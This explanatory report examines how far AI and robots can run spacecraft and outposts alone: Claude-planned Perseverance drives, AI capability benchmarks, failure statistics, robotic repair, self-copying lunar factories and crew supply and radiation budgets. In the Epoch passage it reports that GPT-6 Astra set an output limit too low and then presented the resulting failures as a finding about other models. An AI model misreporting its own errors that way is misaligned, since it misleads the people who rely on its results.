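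The rover also picks some of its own targets. Every NASA Mars rover since Opportunity has had a program that scans wide-angle images and selects spots to photograph in detail. Brown (2026), in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*, reports that a rover chooses targets for its laser with 93 per cent accuracy. The laser vaporises a speck of rock so that an instrument can measure its composition.

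Scientists tell this kind of program in advance what to look for. A high score therefore shows that it follows their preferences well, but is weak evidence that it would notice something they had not thought of. The Space Review's *More than machines* similarly objects that an AI built for efficiency might miss strange rock formations that don't fit its parameters. People still choose where to drill for samples.

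Rovers have the least independence when something breaks. Onboard software compares readings such as temperature and voltage with fixed limits. If a reading crosses its limit, the spacecraft typically enters "safe mode", in which it stops work, protects its power supply and radio link, and waits for people to work out what happened and send a fix. isstracker.pl's *How multi-agent AI can strengthen space missions against the unknown* argues that fixed limits and manual review are becoming inadequate because many faults no longer resemble past ones.

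Waiting is a good response to a fault for a lone rover, which can usually sit still for days, but it would not be good enough for a habitat's air supply. Researchers are working on software that adapts to a fault instead of stopping. They have shown, for instance, that AI could limit the damage to data from InSight, a Mars lander, if one of its wind sensors failed.

Rovers make many small decisions themselves, but these fill in a plan that people wrote. Stahl can therefore be right that every active space mission relies on human control, even though *More than machines* describes rovers making thousands of decisions without human input. The next step would be software that lets the rover draft the plan. In one test at a Mars-like site on Earth, a rover with such software finished a science campaign 80 per cent faster than one using traditional methods.

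### The drives that an AI model planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove the first routes on another world that generative AI had planned. The model, Anthropic's Claude, can interpret images as well as text, and it did the planning that human drivers do before the rover moves. JPL's engineers gave it data and experience from years of driving. Claude then examined orbital photographs and slope measurements, identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path from ten-metre segments. It critiqued its draft, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rovers' programming language.

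The engineers ran those commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict its position and any hazards. They also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more precisely than Claude had. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

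JPL and Anthropic describe the human role differently. JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, using the same imagery and data they rely on. Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level photographs and that the drivers corrected the plan. Anthropic had reason to play down the corrections, so its version is probably more accurate. The change was small, but sand is a serious hazard. The rover Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out. People had planned that route, so human planning is not a perfect standard either.

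Claude planned the routes before the rover set off and did not run on board. AutoNav still handled the details, and NASA published an orbital image showing the planned route and the one Perseverance took. The drives are good evidence that a general-purpose model can do skilled planning on Earth when people check the result, but hardly any evidence of how a machine would perform alone on Mars. Neither organisation describes a human-planned drive over the same ground, so it is hard to say whether Claude's routes were better or worse than a human driver's.

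JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route. That would let the team fit in more drives, though it would not shorten the signal delay. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the Perseverance team, expects generative AI and similar tools to help rovers with kilometre-scale drives and to search large numbers of images for features that might interest scientists.

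### General AI in late 2026

Models have kept improving since those drives. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that public models were still getting better quickly, and time horizons on METR's original chart had been doubling every four months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and supports the trend more than the individual figures. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few human attempts and others had no successful ones. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

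For a spacecraft, the bigger problem is that a time horizon describes tasks on which the model fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's results, which predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person would need, h is the model's time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model had a horizon of 24 hours and succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks a fifth as long. Then k would be about 0.86, and the curve would give 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes. A real model's figure could be quite different, because it depends on the horizon, the steepness and a part of the curve that is hard to measure.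 Even so, a model that did a day's work impressively often could still be far from safe to leave in charge.

AI also seems to perform worse at real jobs than METR's chart suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those found inside OpenAI and 41 times those found inside Google.

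The research group Epoch AI tried giving models its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models each met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. They did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. An AI looking for life on Mars could make the same kind of mistake with a badly set instrument and report a false discovery, with nobody nearby to check the settings.

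Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

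Newsroom America gives a likely reason for the uneven progress. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A computer can check much of a rover's work. For example, it can test a route in a simulator within hours or check whether a schedule exceeds the power supply. It is harder to check a decision about which rock deserves a month's study, because scientists might argue for decades about whether the choice was right.

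Some space tasks with checkable answers have proved difficult too. *AstroReason-Bench Exposes LLM Gaps in Space Planning* (Voss, 2026) describes tests that researchers released in January 2026. AI agents built on language models had to schedule ground stations and plan satellite observations without being trained for these tasks. The agents did substantially worse than specialised programs. They lost track of constraints over long plans, could not manage the huge number of possible combinations and strayed from the laws of orbital motion.

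These results are nearly a year old, and a time horizon that doubled every four months would have grown about sixfold since then. An agent can also hand the scheduling to a specialised program instead of doing the calculations itself, and Voss's article points to such hybrids as the remedy.

### What changes aboard a spacecraft

Many of the skills in these tests would be useful on a spacecraft. A model that can write software, interpret photographs and read thousands of pages of manuals could help plan a mission or trace a fault. Four conditions make such a model harder to rely on when nobody can step in.

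The faults that matter most are rare. AI learns best from many examples, but a well-built spacecraft may suffer a given failure once or never. Engineers can invent faults for the AI to practice on, but only ones they have thought of. Stahl notes that nobody can crash-test an AI-controlled spacecraft around a warehouse as they would a self-driving car, so engineers will probably have to do almost all the testing in simulation. Early research suggests that simulation could be enough to show that a system is ready to fly.

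A spacecraft also rarely gets a second try. If a rover drives off a ledge, there is no spare to replace it. When a model writes bad code on Earth, the test fails and the model tries again, and much of its success on long tasks depends on these retries. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, cites the landings of SpaceX's Falcon 9 boosters as an example of what automatic control can do. SpaceX crashed several boosters before it succeeded, but those boosters had already launched their payloads.

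Onboard computers are much less powerful than the ones that run modern AI. Radiation can corrupt a chip's memory or destroy its circuits, so designers use hardened processors that lag many years behind ordinary ones. Perseverance's main processor runs at up to 200 megahertz, slower than a cheap phone's, and its nuclear generator supplied about 110 watts when the mission began. A single high-end AI chip in a data centre can draw 700 watts, and the largest models run on many such chips at once, so the rover could not run anything like the model that planned its route.

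Data from other worlds are scarce as well. Orbiters have photographed Mars in detail, but rovers have explored only a few sites, and nobody has confirmed life anywhere except Earth. Cooper (2026), in *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?*, reports new research suggesting that AI can be repeatedly fooled into mistaking non-life for life. People have no examples of alien life to learn from either, but they can debate a doubtful result for years, while a program on a distant lander may have to decide before its battery runs out.

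### Sceptics and the reply from the ground

In *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, a July 2026 article for Science News, Tremper (2026) writes that AI in science fiction can navigate the unknown and keep travellers safe, but real AI is "not intelligent enough to do that yet". Tremper's version for younger readers, *AI ... in space!* (2026), calls today's AI too finicky and error-prone to run a ship. Camp (2026), who introduces the July article for investors in *Space tech*, writes more specifically that AI is excellent at sorting through large amounts of data but struggles to adapt to unprecedented events, which are common in space, where a mistake can be fatal. Camp recommends that AI do the heavy computing while human experts on the ground make the final decisions.

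The sceptics are right that AI should not yet be put in charge of a ship that has to look after its passengers alone. The models of late 2026 fail too often, and nobody can yet show how they will behave in situations no one has tested. Lack of intelligence is a less convincing explanation, because these models can do many technical tasks that would defeat most astronauts. More intelligence might help with both problems, but engineers would still need a way to prove that it had.

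Camp's remedy is also limited, because the people with the final say need time to decide. They have it when a rover is parked in front of a rock, but they had none in DART's last minute. A crew on Mars could not wait 40 minutes for advice about a leak, so the crew or a machine with them would have to deal with it.

The Perseverance drives suggest that keeping the large model on Earth and sending only its instructions to Mars could address several of the sceptics' worries. The model can then use as much power as a data centre supplies, and radiation on Mars doesn't affect it. Engineers can replace it whenever a better one appears, so a rover launched in 2020 could follow a route planned by a 2025 model. People can also check each plan before sending it.

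This arrangement works for anything that can wait for the next message from Earth, which includes most of what rovers do now. For emergencies, a model on Earth could write responses in advance and test them in simulation, and the rover's modest computer could store them. This would cover far more faults than people could prepare for by hand, but not those the model failed to anticipate.

Spacecraft may also come to use more AI because human control becomes impractical. In the opinion article *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) argues that satellite fleets are becoming too large for human operators to manage and that AI will soon be able to help, if the industry lets it. Stahl likewise suspects that the largest obstacle is how space agencies work. As early as 1980, a panel led by the astronomer Carl Sagan called NASA's attitude to machine intelligence "conservative and unimaginative".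 NASA has since built AI into some missions, but Stahl thinks that officials still tend to see it as an added risk, even though it could make a mission more reliable. Their caution is easier to defend for a one-off Mars lander than for one satellite in a fleet of thousands.

### Asking for the record

To test a claim that a machine can run a spacecraft or an outpost by itself, readers can ask which unplanned events it has handled without help and how often it has failed.

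An event is unplanned only if the designers had not prepared a response to it, so steering round a boulder does not count for much. "Without help" rules out actions that people approved first. Going into safe mode deserves partial credit, since the machine has protected itself but left the problem for someone else to solve. The number of failures means little without the number of attempts and the consequences of a failure. If the laser-targeting program is wrong 7 per cent of the time, scientists lose a few measurements, but the same error rate in a program that controls an airlock would kill people.

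By this test, Claude has planned two drives without an accident and has handled no unplanned events alone. Two drives are little evidence of reliability, because a planner that failed on one drive in three would still complete two in a row 44 per cent of the time.

An older system operated more independently. Space Ambition's *AI Pilots* reports that in 1999 a program called Remote Agent took charge of the high-level operation of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, the first time AI had done this in deep space. Remote Agent recovered from several faults that engineers simulated. The only unplanned fault was a timing error in its own code that tests on Earth had missed. It stalled the program, and controllers had to intervene. One experiment lasting a few days can't establish a failure rate.

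If a system completes n independent trials without failing, its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. To show at that level of confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, its makers would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure.

An outpost might need a better record than that. If a machine had to make one life-or-death decision a day for 300 days, a 95 per cent chance of getting every one right would require an error rate of no more than about one in 5,800. Proving that it was this reliable would take more than 17,000 trials without a failure. People have not met this standard in space, and decisions by NASA's managers contributed to both shuttle disasters. A fair test would therefore compare the machine with human controllers or a crew handling the same events.

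Simulators can run thousands of trials quickly, but only with faults that someone has programmed into them. Large satellite fleets could provide trials with real faults. A fault that strikes a given satellite once in a thousand years on average would occur about ten times a year in a fleet of 10,000, and an operator who let software respond could count how often the software fixed the problem. We could learn a good deal from those counts about how software handles faults in computers, batteries and radios in orbit, but much less about how it would handle dust in a Martian air filter. Those trials would have to take place on Mars or somewhere very like it.

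## Checking whether machines can build, repair and copy themselves

Even if software correctly diagnoses a clogged air filter on Mars, replacing it still requires a robot and a new filter. An uncrewed outpost would have to handle thousands of such jobs with only the tools and parts already there. NASA once nearly assigned a difficult repair in orbit to a robot, and its astronauts later learned what the job involved.

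### The robot that nearly repaired Hubble

Space shuttle crews serviced the Hubble Space Telescope four times between 1993 and 2002. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, cancelled the fifth visit as too dangerous, and the agency asked engineers whether a robot could go instead. One promising candidate was Dextre, a two-armed robot that a Canadian company had built for the International Space Station. Operators on Earth would have controlled it with a two-second delay. *Robo Repairmen* (Behar, 2005) describes a video of Dextre opening panel doors on a full-size replica of Hubble, twisting bolts and pulling out power cords.

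The National Research Council's *Assessment of Options for Extending the Life of the Hubble Space Telescope* (2005) put the risk of not getting three more years of science from Hubble at about 80 per cent if a robot did the repair and 30 per cent if astronauts did. Part of the difference was timing, since the council's committee expected the robot to launch in February 2010, more than two years after Hubble would have stopped observing. The repair itself could also go wrong in many ways. The robot could drop a tool, lose hold of a cable, or bend a connector's pins without its cameras showing the damage. The committee noted that shuttle crews had also encountered bent pins, and had used spare cables to get around the problem.

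The committee also worried, correctly, that something else on Hubble would break after engineers had settled the robot's design. O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin, restored the shuttle mission in 2006, but a camera and the unit that formats Hubble's scientific data both failed before the shuttle flew in May 2009. The plan for the robot had covered only batteries, gyroscopes and two new instruments. The committee was too pessimistic about timing, though, because Hubble was still worth repairing in May 2009, only nine months before the robot's expected launch.

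During the 2009 mission to service Hubble, astronaut Mike Massimino stripped a screw while removing a handrail that covered 111 more screws and a dead power supply. According to *Astronauts Repair Key Hubble Device in Tough Spacewalk*, the failure was so simple that NASA had never expected or simulated it. NASA's *10 Years Ago, Hubble’s Final Servicing Mission Made It Better Than Ever* (2019) recounts that work stopped for four hours, until a team on the ground suggested tearing the handrail off. Massimino then pulled it free.

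This is weaker evidence for astronauts than it first seems. People on Earth came up with the idea, and they or an AI model could have done the same for a robot. A robot also wouldn't have had a spacesuit that a sharp edge could puncture. Massimino himself contributed the strength to pull off a part that wasn't designed to come off, and enough control to do it without wrecking the telescope.

Paul Cooper, an executive at Dextre's maker, told Behar that a robot would have had the advantage of patience, because it could spend days or weeks trying different things. The shuttle crew's five two-person spacewalks came to less than 80 person-hours of work, while a robot working day and night at a fifth of an astronaut's speed would do the equivalent of 144 in a month. But patience only helps with jobs that the robot can eventually do. Kathy Thornton, who had repaired Hubble in 1993, pointed out that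 most of its latches and connectors were made for human hands, and that few robotic tools could catch things that floated away.

### Six things that stop a machine

**Dust** gets into joints and seals, and it covers solar panels and the radiators that shed heat. Lunar dust is especially abrasive because no wind or water has rounded the grains. *NASA wants to send humanoid robots to the moon* (Paul, 2026) lists dust, radiation and weightlessness among the reasons a reliable space robot is much harder to build than one for Earth. On Mars, dust ended the InSight lander's mission in 2022 by blocking light from its solar panels.

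**Cold** stiffens grease, weakens batteries and cracks joints between materials that shrink at different rates. Over most of the Moon, night lasts about two weeks and the temperature falls below −130 °C. Cold can also make a small fault permanent. If Hubble's batteries had run too low, its structure would have cooled past its limits and nobody could have restored it to scientific use.

**Joints** wear out because they move. One of the rover Spirit's six wheels stopped turning in 2006, and its drivers had it drag the wheel for three years until the rover got stuck in sand. Behar watched a one-ton repair robot called Ranger leak, twitch and jam a joint during a test in a Maryland water tank, with its designer in the tank in scuba gear.

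**Grip and touch** let a person feel when a screw thread is starting to strip, so they can slow down. A robot needs force sensors in its joints and software that reacts to them quickly. In 2005 a small German arm outside the space station tested joints that controllers could make stiff or soft.

Touch is only useful if the robot has a suitable tool. InSight carried a 40-centimetre probe, called the mole, meant to hammer itself at least three metres into the ground and measure the temperature there. Engineers had designed it for the soil found on earlier missions, but JPL's *NASA InSight’s ‘Mole’ Ends Its Journey on Mars* (2021) explains that the soil at InSight's site clumped instead of gripping the probe. For nearly two years the team used the lander's arm in ways nobody had planned, pushing on the mole and scraping soil over it, but got its top only two or three centimetres below the surface.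 They understood the problem and had plenty of time, so better reasoning might not have saved the mole. An astronaut might not have saved it either. On Apollo 15, David Scott had a power drill and still couldn't get his heat probes much more than half as deep as planned.

**Power** limits how much heavy work a machine can do. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a small starter factory for the Moon that would draw about 64 kilowatts, nearly 600 times what the Perseverance rover's generator supplied at landing.

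The clearest example of the need for spare parts is Robonaut 2, a humanoid torso that NASA sent to the space station in 2011. *Robonaut Returns to Earth for Repairs After Seven Years on Space Station* reports that the robot began shutting down unexpectedly after it received legs and new computers in 2014. NASA engineers traced the fault to a missing return wire. Without it, current flowed back through a path that was too small, and a connector overheated. The wire had been missing from the start, but the old computers drew too little power to expose the problem. Robonaut 2 had astronauts beside it, experts on the radio and regular cargo deliveries, but it still had to be returned to Earth in 2018 because the engineers judged that the repair would have been very difficult in orbit.

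The Space Review's *The robotic space station* proposes three ways to handle breakdowns on a station with no crew: carry two of every essential robot, replace whole modules instead of mending them, and research robots that repair other robots, of which few examples exist. The first two should work well for a while, because replacing a robot or module is easier than repairing it, but each replacement uses up a spare.

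### What NASA's robots can do now

At Johnson Space Center in Houston, NASA's Dexterous Robotics Team works with Valkyrie, a humanoid about 1.8 metres tall that dates from 2013. Its human shape could eventually let it use the same tools and equipment as people, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots in space* (2023). Jenkins (2026) reports in *NASA humanoid robot completes decade-long Edinburgh mission* that NASA wanted such robots to reach Mars years before any crew. One Valkyrie spent ten years at the University of Edinburgh and returned to the United States in 2026. When it arrived in Scotland, it could walk only on flat ground and make simple movements such as holding an object, according to The Debrief's *NASA's Humanoid Robot Valkyrie*. Dozens of researchers in Edinburgh improved its abilities.

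NASA says its humanoids have dexterity close to a person's, but the tasks it has shown are more modest. In tests that NASA described in June 2026, a robot running a Colorado company's software passed cargo bags through a hatch and put them in storage bins. A photograph with Grimm (2026), in *Reliable Robots*, shows Valkyrie lifting a duffel bag while a man in a virtual-reality headset apparently controls it. Handling cargo would save a crew many hours, but it is much easier than replacing a power supply behind 111 screws.

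Remote control also has limited value even near Earth. In *NASA's Robonaut to Return to Space Station With Legs Attached*, Robonaut's developers told IEEE Spectrum that they wanted the robot to work without help as far as possible, because if a controller on the ground has to do the job through the robot, "it's not worth it". Rice University's *Rice and NASA launch world’s first open-source remote space robotics simulator* describes a newer tool for developing robots that would work inside vehicles and habitats.

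Repairing a habitat between crews is still a research project. *Robots to help with human habitation in space* (Burrows, 2024) describes a NASA-funded group that is asking, for instance, what should happen if a meteorite punctures a habitat while it is empty. *explore autonomous systems and robotics* (2024) rates technologies on NASA's nine-point scale, where 9 means proven in space. A free-flying robot inside the space station scores 7, and a prototype lunar digger scores 5. A modular vehicle that could be serviced on the Moon scores only 3, which roughly means the idea has been demonstrated in a laboratory.

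Forecasts in this field deserve caution. *Bridging the Gap Between Man and Machine* was written when NASA planned to return people to the Moon by 2020. In it, a robotics leader at the agency believed that robots could build habitats there by that date if researchers concentrated on perception and manipulation. No robot has built one yet. Shaun Azimi, the head of the Houston team, now says that its aim is to make human exploration safer and more sustainable, not to replace explorers.

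### Closure

Spares run out, so an outpost that is to last without deliveries must make its own. Closure is the share of its own mass that a factory or colony can make from local materials. If closure is c, then building M tonnes of equipment requires

mass from Earth = (1 − c) × M

The table applies this to an industry of 10,000 tonnes. The last column assumes that a tenth of the equipment wears out each year.

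| Closure | From Earth to build it | Equipment built per tonne imported | From Earth each year to replace worn parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| 96% | 400 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 100% | none | no limit | none |

Metzger and colleagues price launches to low orbit at $10,000 a kilogram and assume that landing one kilogram on the Moon requires launching four. Launching the imports would then cost $16 billion at 96 per cent closure and $80 billion at 80 per cent. Launch prices have fallen since, which makes low closure more affordable.

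An industry that starts with an 8-tonne seed and doubles ten times reaches 8,192 tonnes. At 96 per cent closure, it needs about 41 tonnes from Earth for the first seven doublings and about 287 tonnes for the last three. A project could therefore look nearly self-sufficient for most of its history and then become very expensive.

Percentages by mass can also make a factory seem more independent than it is. A factory that makes 99.9 per cent of its own mass but can't make bearings will stop when its bearings wear out.

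### Growing a factory from a seed

In 1980 a summer study at NASA's Ames Research Center concluded that self-reproducing machines were possible in theory, and sketched one for the Moon. The factory would have weighed 100 tonnes, including 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of robots for assembly and repair. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, notes that the design assumed the factory could make only 80 per cent of each copy's mass, so the other 20 tonnes would have had to come from Earth. A factory that could make all of its own parts would have been heavier.

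Metzger and colleagues propose starting with much less. Their seed weighs 7.7 tonnes and contains diggers, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid assemblers. It would make a cruder second generation, because it could not copy itself. These machines would be made of poor alloys and weigh 2.5 times as much for the same job. Each generation would improve on the last, roughly repeating on the Moon the industrial progress of the 1700s to the 2000s in a few decades. Operators on Earth would run the robots at first and gradually hand over control.

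In the slower version of their model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years become 156 tonnes of industry with 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, 41 tonnes become as many as 40,000, with up to 100,000 robots. The growth is so steep that modest changes in the assumptions make an enormous difference:

- If the solar panels get sunlight 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, the industry ends up less than a tenth of the size.
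- If the robots assemble things at a third of the expected speed, Earth has to send 83 tonnes instead of 41, or wait another six to eight years.
- The printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour. At that speed each generation might have to work for ten years, with machines breaking down all the while.

Printer speed looks less worrying now. Printers that build metal parts from melted welding wire can lay down several kilograms an hour on Earth, although a lunar factory would have to make the wire.

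A more serious weakness is that the model has no failure rate for its machines. It makes a rough allowance for breakdowns by retiring most equipment after one generation, which the authors consider conservative. But in his later paper Metzger, one of the strongest advocates of a robotic lunar industry, concedes that without a human outpost nearby the model "may prove far too simplistic", because hardware would fail with nobody there to fix it. He therefore assumes that astronauts will live nearby while the industry grows, and cites an estimate of $88 billion for a small ice-mining outpost. He thinks astronauts are not strictly required but would make the start faster and easier.

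### Why chips come last

Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the 7.7-tonne seed, or 5 per cent. If everything else were made on the Moon, closure would be about 95 per cent. Metzger and colleagues nevertheless leave computer chips until the fifth of six generations, after robots have used 80 tonnes of construction equipment to put up dust-free buildings.

A chip factory needs extremely pure silicon, many chemicals, very clean air and water, and hundreds of steps that each have to work. It also needs lithography machines, which print the circuits with light. The most advanced ones weigh roughly 150 tonnes, about 20 times as much as the whole seed, and depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. Metzger and colleagues expect that a lunar factory could use older, simpler chips, but even those require a far more elaborate industry than casting metal parts for a digger does.

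Chips are also the easiest part to import, because they weigh so little. If they made up a thousandth of the mass of a 10,000-tonne industry, they would weigh 10 tonnes, which one large lander might carry. After the industry had doubled ten more times, it would need about 10,000 tonnes of chips. An outpost that mines ice or runs telescopes could buy its chips from Earth indefinitely, but an industry meant to keep growing, or to survive the loss of Earth, would eventually have to make its own.

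Most designs for partly self-copying machines rely on electronics made elsewhere. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that began at the University of Bath in 2005, prints many of its own plastic parts, but its owners buy the motors and electronics. Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein's 2020 concept for a small self-copying probe, a step towards probes that might one day visit other stars, also uses microelectronics from Earth. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has suggested avoiding chips altogether by building lunar machines with vacuum tubes, which are bulky but much simpler to make. The machines could then make more of their own parts, but they would have less computing power and would be very unlikely to run modern AI on hardware they made themselves.

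### The case for fully automated colonies

Campa, Szocik and Braddock (2019), in *Why space colonization will be fully automated*, expect machines to occupy other worlds and crewed missions to play a supporting role. They give three reasons: space mining is very profitable, people cannot survive for long in space, and automation is already spreading on Earth.

The claim about mining is the weakest. No company has profited from mining beyond Earth. Metzger, who is enthusiastic about the idea, thinks governments would have to invest for two to four decades before a self-sufficient industry repaid them. The best early product is probably water for rocket fuel, since customers in space would otherwise have to launch it from Earth. Cheaper rockets would help miners send equipment, but would also help their competitors send water from Earth.

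People are frail, but it is too strong to say they "cannot survive" in space. Valeri Polyakov spent 437 consecutive days in orbit in 1994 and 1995. However, he received regular deliveries, and the Earth's magnetic field protected him from much of the radiation. Nobody knows whether people could stay healthy for decades, or have healthy children, on the Moon or Mars. Frailty is a good reason to send machines first, but it would rule out settlers only if no shelter could protect them, and those machines might build better shelters.

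Automation is also increasing. Metzger describes a factory in Japan where robots build about 50 other robots in 24 hours and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. But it gets its materials, chips and electricity from the rest of Japan, and technicians can walk in when something breaks. Good opportunities to fly to Mars come about every 26 months, so a factory there would have to run alone some 26 times as long, with far fewer suppliers. The Japanese factory shows that robots can assemble robots from parts, but closure would require them to make the parts too.

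Together, the three reasons make it likely that machines will do most of the early work beyond Earth, but they don't show that people will stay away once that work is done.

Anatoly Petrukovich, director of the Space Research Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о замене космонавтов на роботов* (2026) reports him saying that if robots took over the work people do in spacesuits, on the Moon or near Earth, it would be a radical leap in our ability to build things in space. He is probably right, because spacesuit hours are scarce and dangerous and a robot could work through the night. Robots could do this work while people supervised from inside a station. A Russian company planned to send a robotic torso called Teledroid to the space station in late 2026 for a cosmonaut aboard to operate.

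### What better AI would change

AI would help with every one of these limits, but not to the same degree.

| Limit | What better AI could do | What would still take materials and manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | Notice wear early and plan cleaning | Seals, filters and coatings that last |
| Cold and power | Decide what to keep warm and what to switch off | Heaters, batteries, solar panels or a reactor |
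| Worn joints | Predict failures and work around a bad joint | New bearings, motors and lubricants |
| Grip and touch | Supply most of the skill | Strong fingers with sensors that survive outdoors |
| Spare parts | Find the fault and redesign a part for the printer | Suitable metal or plastic, and a working printer |
| Chips | Design simpler chips and get by with fewer | Clean rooms, pure chemicals and lithography machines |

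The largest gains should come in grip and touch, because much of the difference between clumsy and deft robots is in how they control their hands. AI could also prevent faults by catching design errors before launch. Robonaut's missing wire was one such error, and software that checked every circuit for a return path to the power supply might have caught it.

Greater intelligence matters less for closure. Metzger and colleagues thought that robots that learn from simple rewards and punishments, as mice do, would be clever enough to complete their lunar industry. Their plan depends more on printer speed, sunlight and alloy quality than on the robots' intelligence. AI may well help engineers on Earth invent better alloys and smaller chip factories, but people or robots would still have to build them and find out how long they last in lunar dust.

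Much of that testing could happen on Earth. Engineers could seal a robotic factory in a desert with crushed rock and solar panels, send nothing in for 26 months, and then weigh what it had made and count what had broken. The Moon is much harsher than a desert, so this test could rule out a factory design but could not prove that it would work in space.

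## Changing the traveller: implants, gene editing and uploaded minds

While a robot on Mars needs parts when it breaks, a person there needs a habitat that keeps working. Since Bernal, some writers have hoped to alter people so that they can live in a simpler habitat, or without one. Whether an alteration would help depends on which of the body's needs it removes.

### Air, water and food

NASA plans its supplies around an astronaut who weighs 82 kilograms and exercises for 90 minutes a day. *Logistics Rates and Assumptions For Future Human Spaceflight Missions Beyond LEO* (Lynch, Goodliff and colleagues, 2023) lists the daily amounts per person. The table shows these amounts multiplied by 3,600, for four people on a 900-day Mars mission.

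| Supply | Per person per day | Four people, 900 days, no recycling | The same with recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.89 kg | 3.2 tonnes | made from water |
| Water | 3.99 kg | 14.4 tonnes | about 0.4 tonnes |
| Packaged food | 2.39 kg | 8.6 tonnes | 8.6 tonnes |
| Total | 7.27 kg | 26.2 tonnes | about 9.0 tonnes |

The totals without recycling leave out the weight of containers. The oxygen would fill 90 of NASA's high-pressure tanks, which together weigh 4.8 tonnes empty, more than the oxygen itself. The crew would also need 6.3 tonnes of chemical canisters to absorb the carbon dioxide they breathed out.

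The last column assumes equipment like the space station's, which makes oxygen by splitting water and recovers water from urine, sweat and breath. NASA reports that the station now recovers 98 per cent of its water, up from 93 or 94 per cent before it had a device that dries the brine left over from urine. Ewert and Stromgren (2019), in *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions*, calculate that each person needs 5.03 kilograms of water a day, including the water used to make oxygen, and the table assumes that the crew loses 2 per cent of this. In theory, their system recovers 5.33 kilograms a day, so the crew would need no extra water. The surplus comes from packaged food, which is about 40 per cent water, and from the water the body makes when it burns the food. In practice, leaks, spacewalks, experiments and maintenance use up the surplus, and the station still needs deliveries.

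Food makes up 96 per cent of what is left after recycling, since growing it in space is still at an early stage. The table does not include the weight of the recycling machinery and its spare parts.

A crew also needs conditions that no single shipment can supply permanently. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) specifies oxygen at a pressure of 145 to 155 millimetres of mercury, close to its pressure at sea level, and temperatures between 18 and 27 °C. The Martian atmosphere has a total pressure of about 5 millimetres of mercury and contains almost no oxygen.

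### Radiation

The Curiosity rover carried a radiation detector that worked during the flight to Mars as well as on the surface. *Radiation on Mars 'Manageable' for Manned Mission, Curiosity Rover Reveals* gives the results as 1.84 millisieverts a day in transit and 0.64 a day on Mars. The sievert is a unit of radiation exposure that allows for how much harm each kind of radiation does to living tissue. For a mission with 180 days of travel each way and 500 days on Mars, the dose would be

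(360 × 1.84) + (500 × 0.64) = 662 + 320 = 982 millisieverts

which agrees with the estimate of about one sievert in JPL's *Radiation Exposure Comparisons with Mars Trip Calculation* (2013). The limit for an astronaut's whole career is 600 millisieverts, according to NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023). At Curiosity's rates, a crew would pass it after about 420 days on Mars, with the flight home still to come. Scientific American's *New Space Radiation Limits Needed for NASA Astronauts, Report Says* reports that NASA would probably have to request waivers for them.

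Other estimates differ, mainly over the flight. *Measurements of Energetic Particle Radiation in Transit to Mars* puts the shortest round trip at 660 millisieverts, give or take 120. *Health threat from cosmic radiation during a manned mission to Mars* (2020) puts the round trip at 906 to 1,554 millisieverts, probably in part because it assumes a slower route that saves fuel. Curiosity also took its measurements near the peak of the Sun's 11-year cycle, when fewer cosmic rays get through, so a crew flying at another time might receive a higher dose.

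NASA's limit corresponds to an average risk of about 3 per cent of dying from cancer caused by the radiation. If the risk rises in proportion to the dose, 982 millisieverts would mean about 5 per cent. That is serious, but of the same order as the share of astronauts who have died on spaceflights, and plenty of volunteers would accept it.

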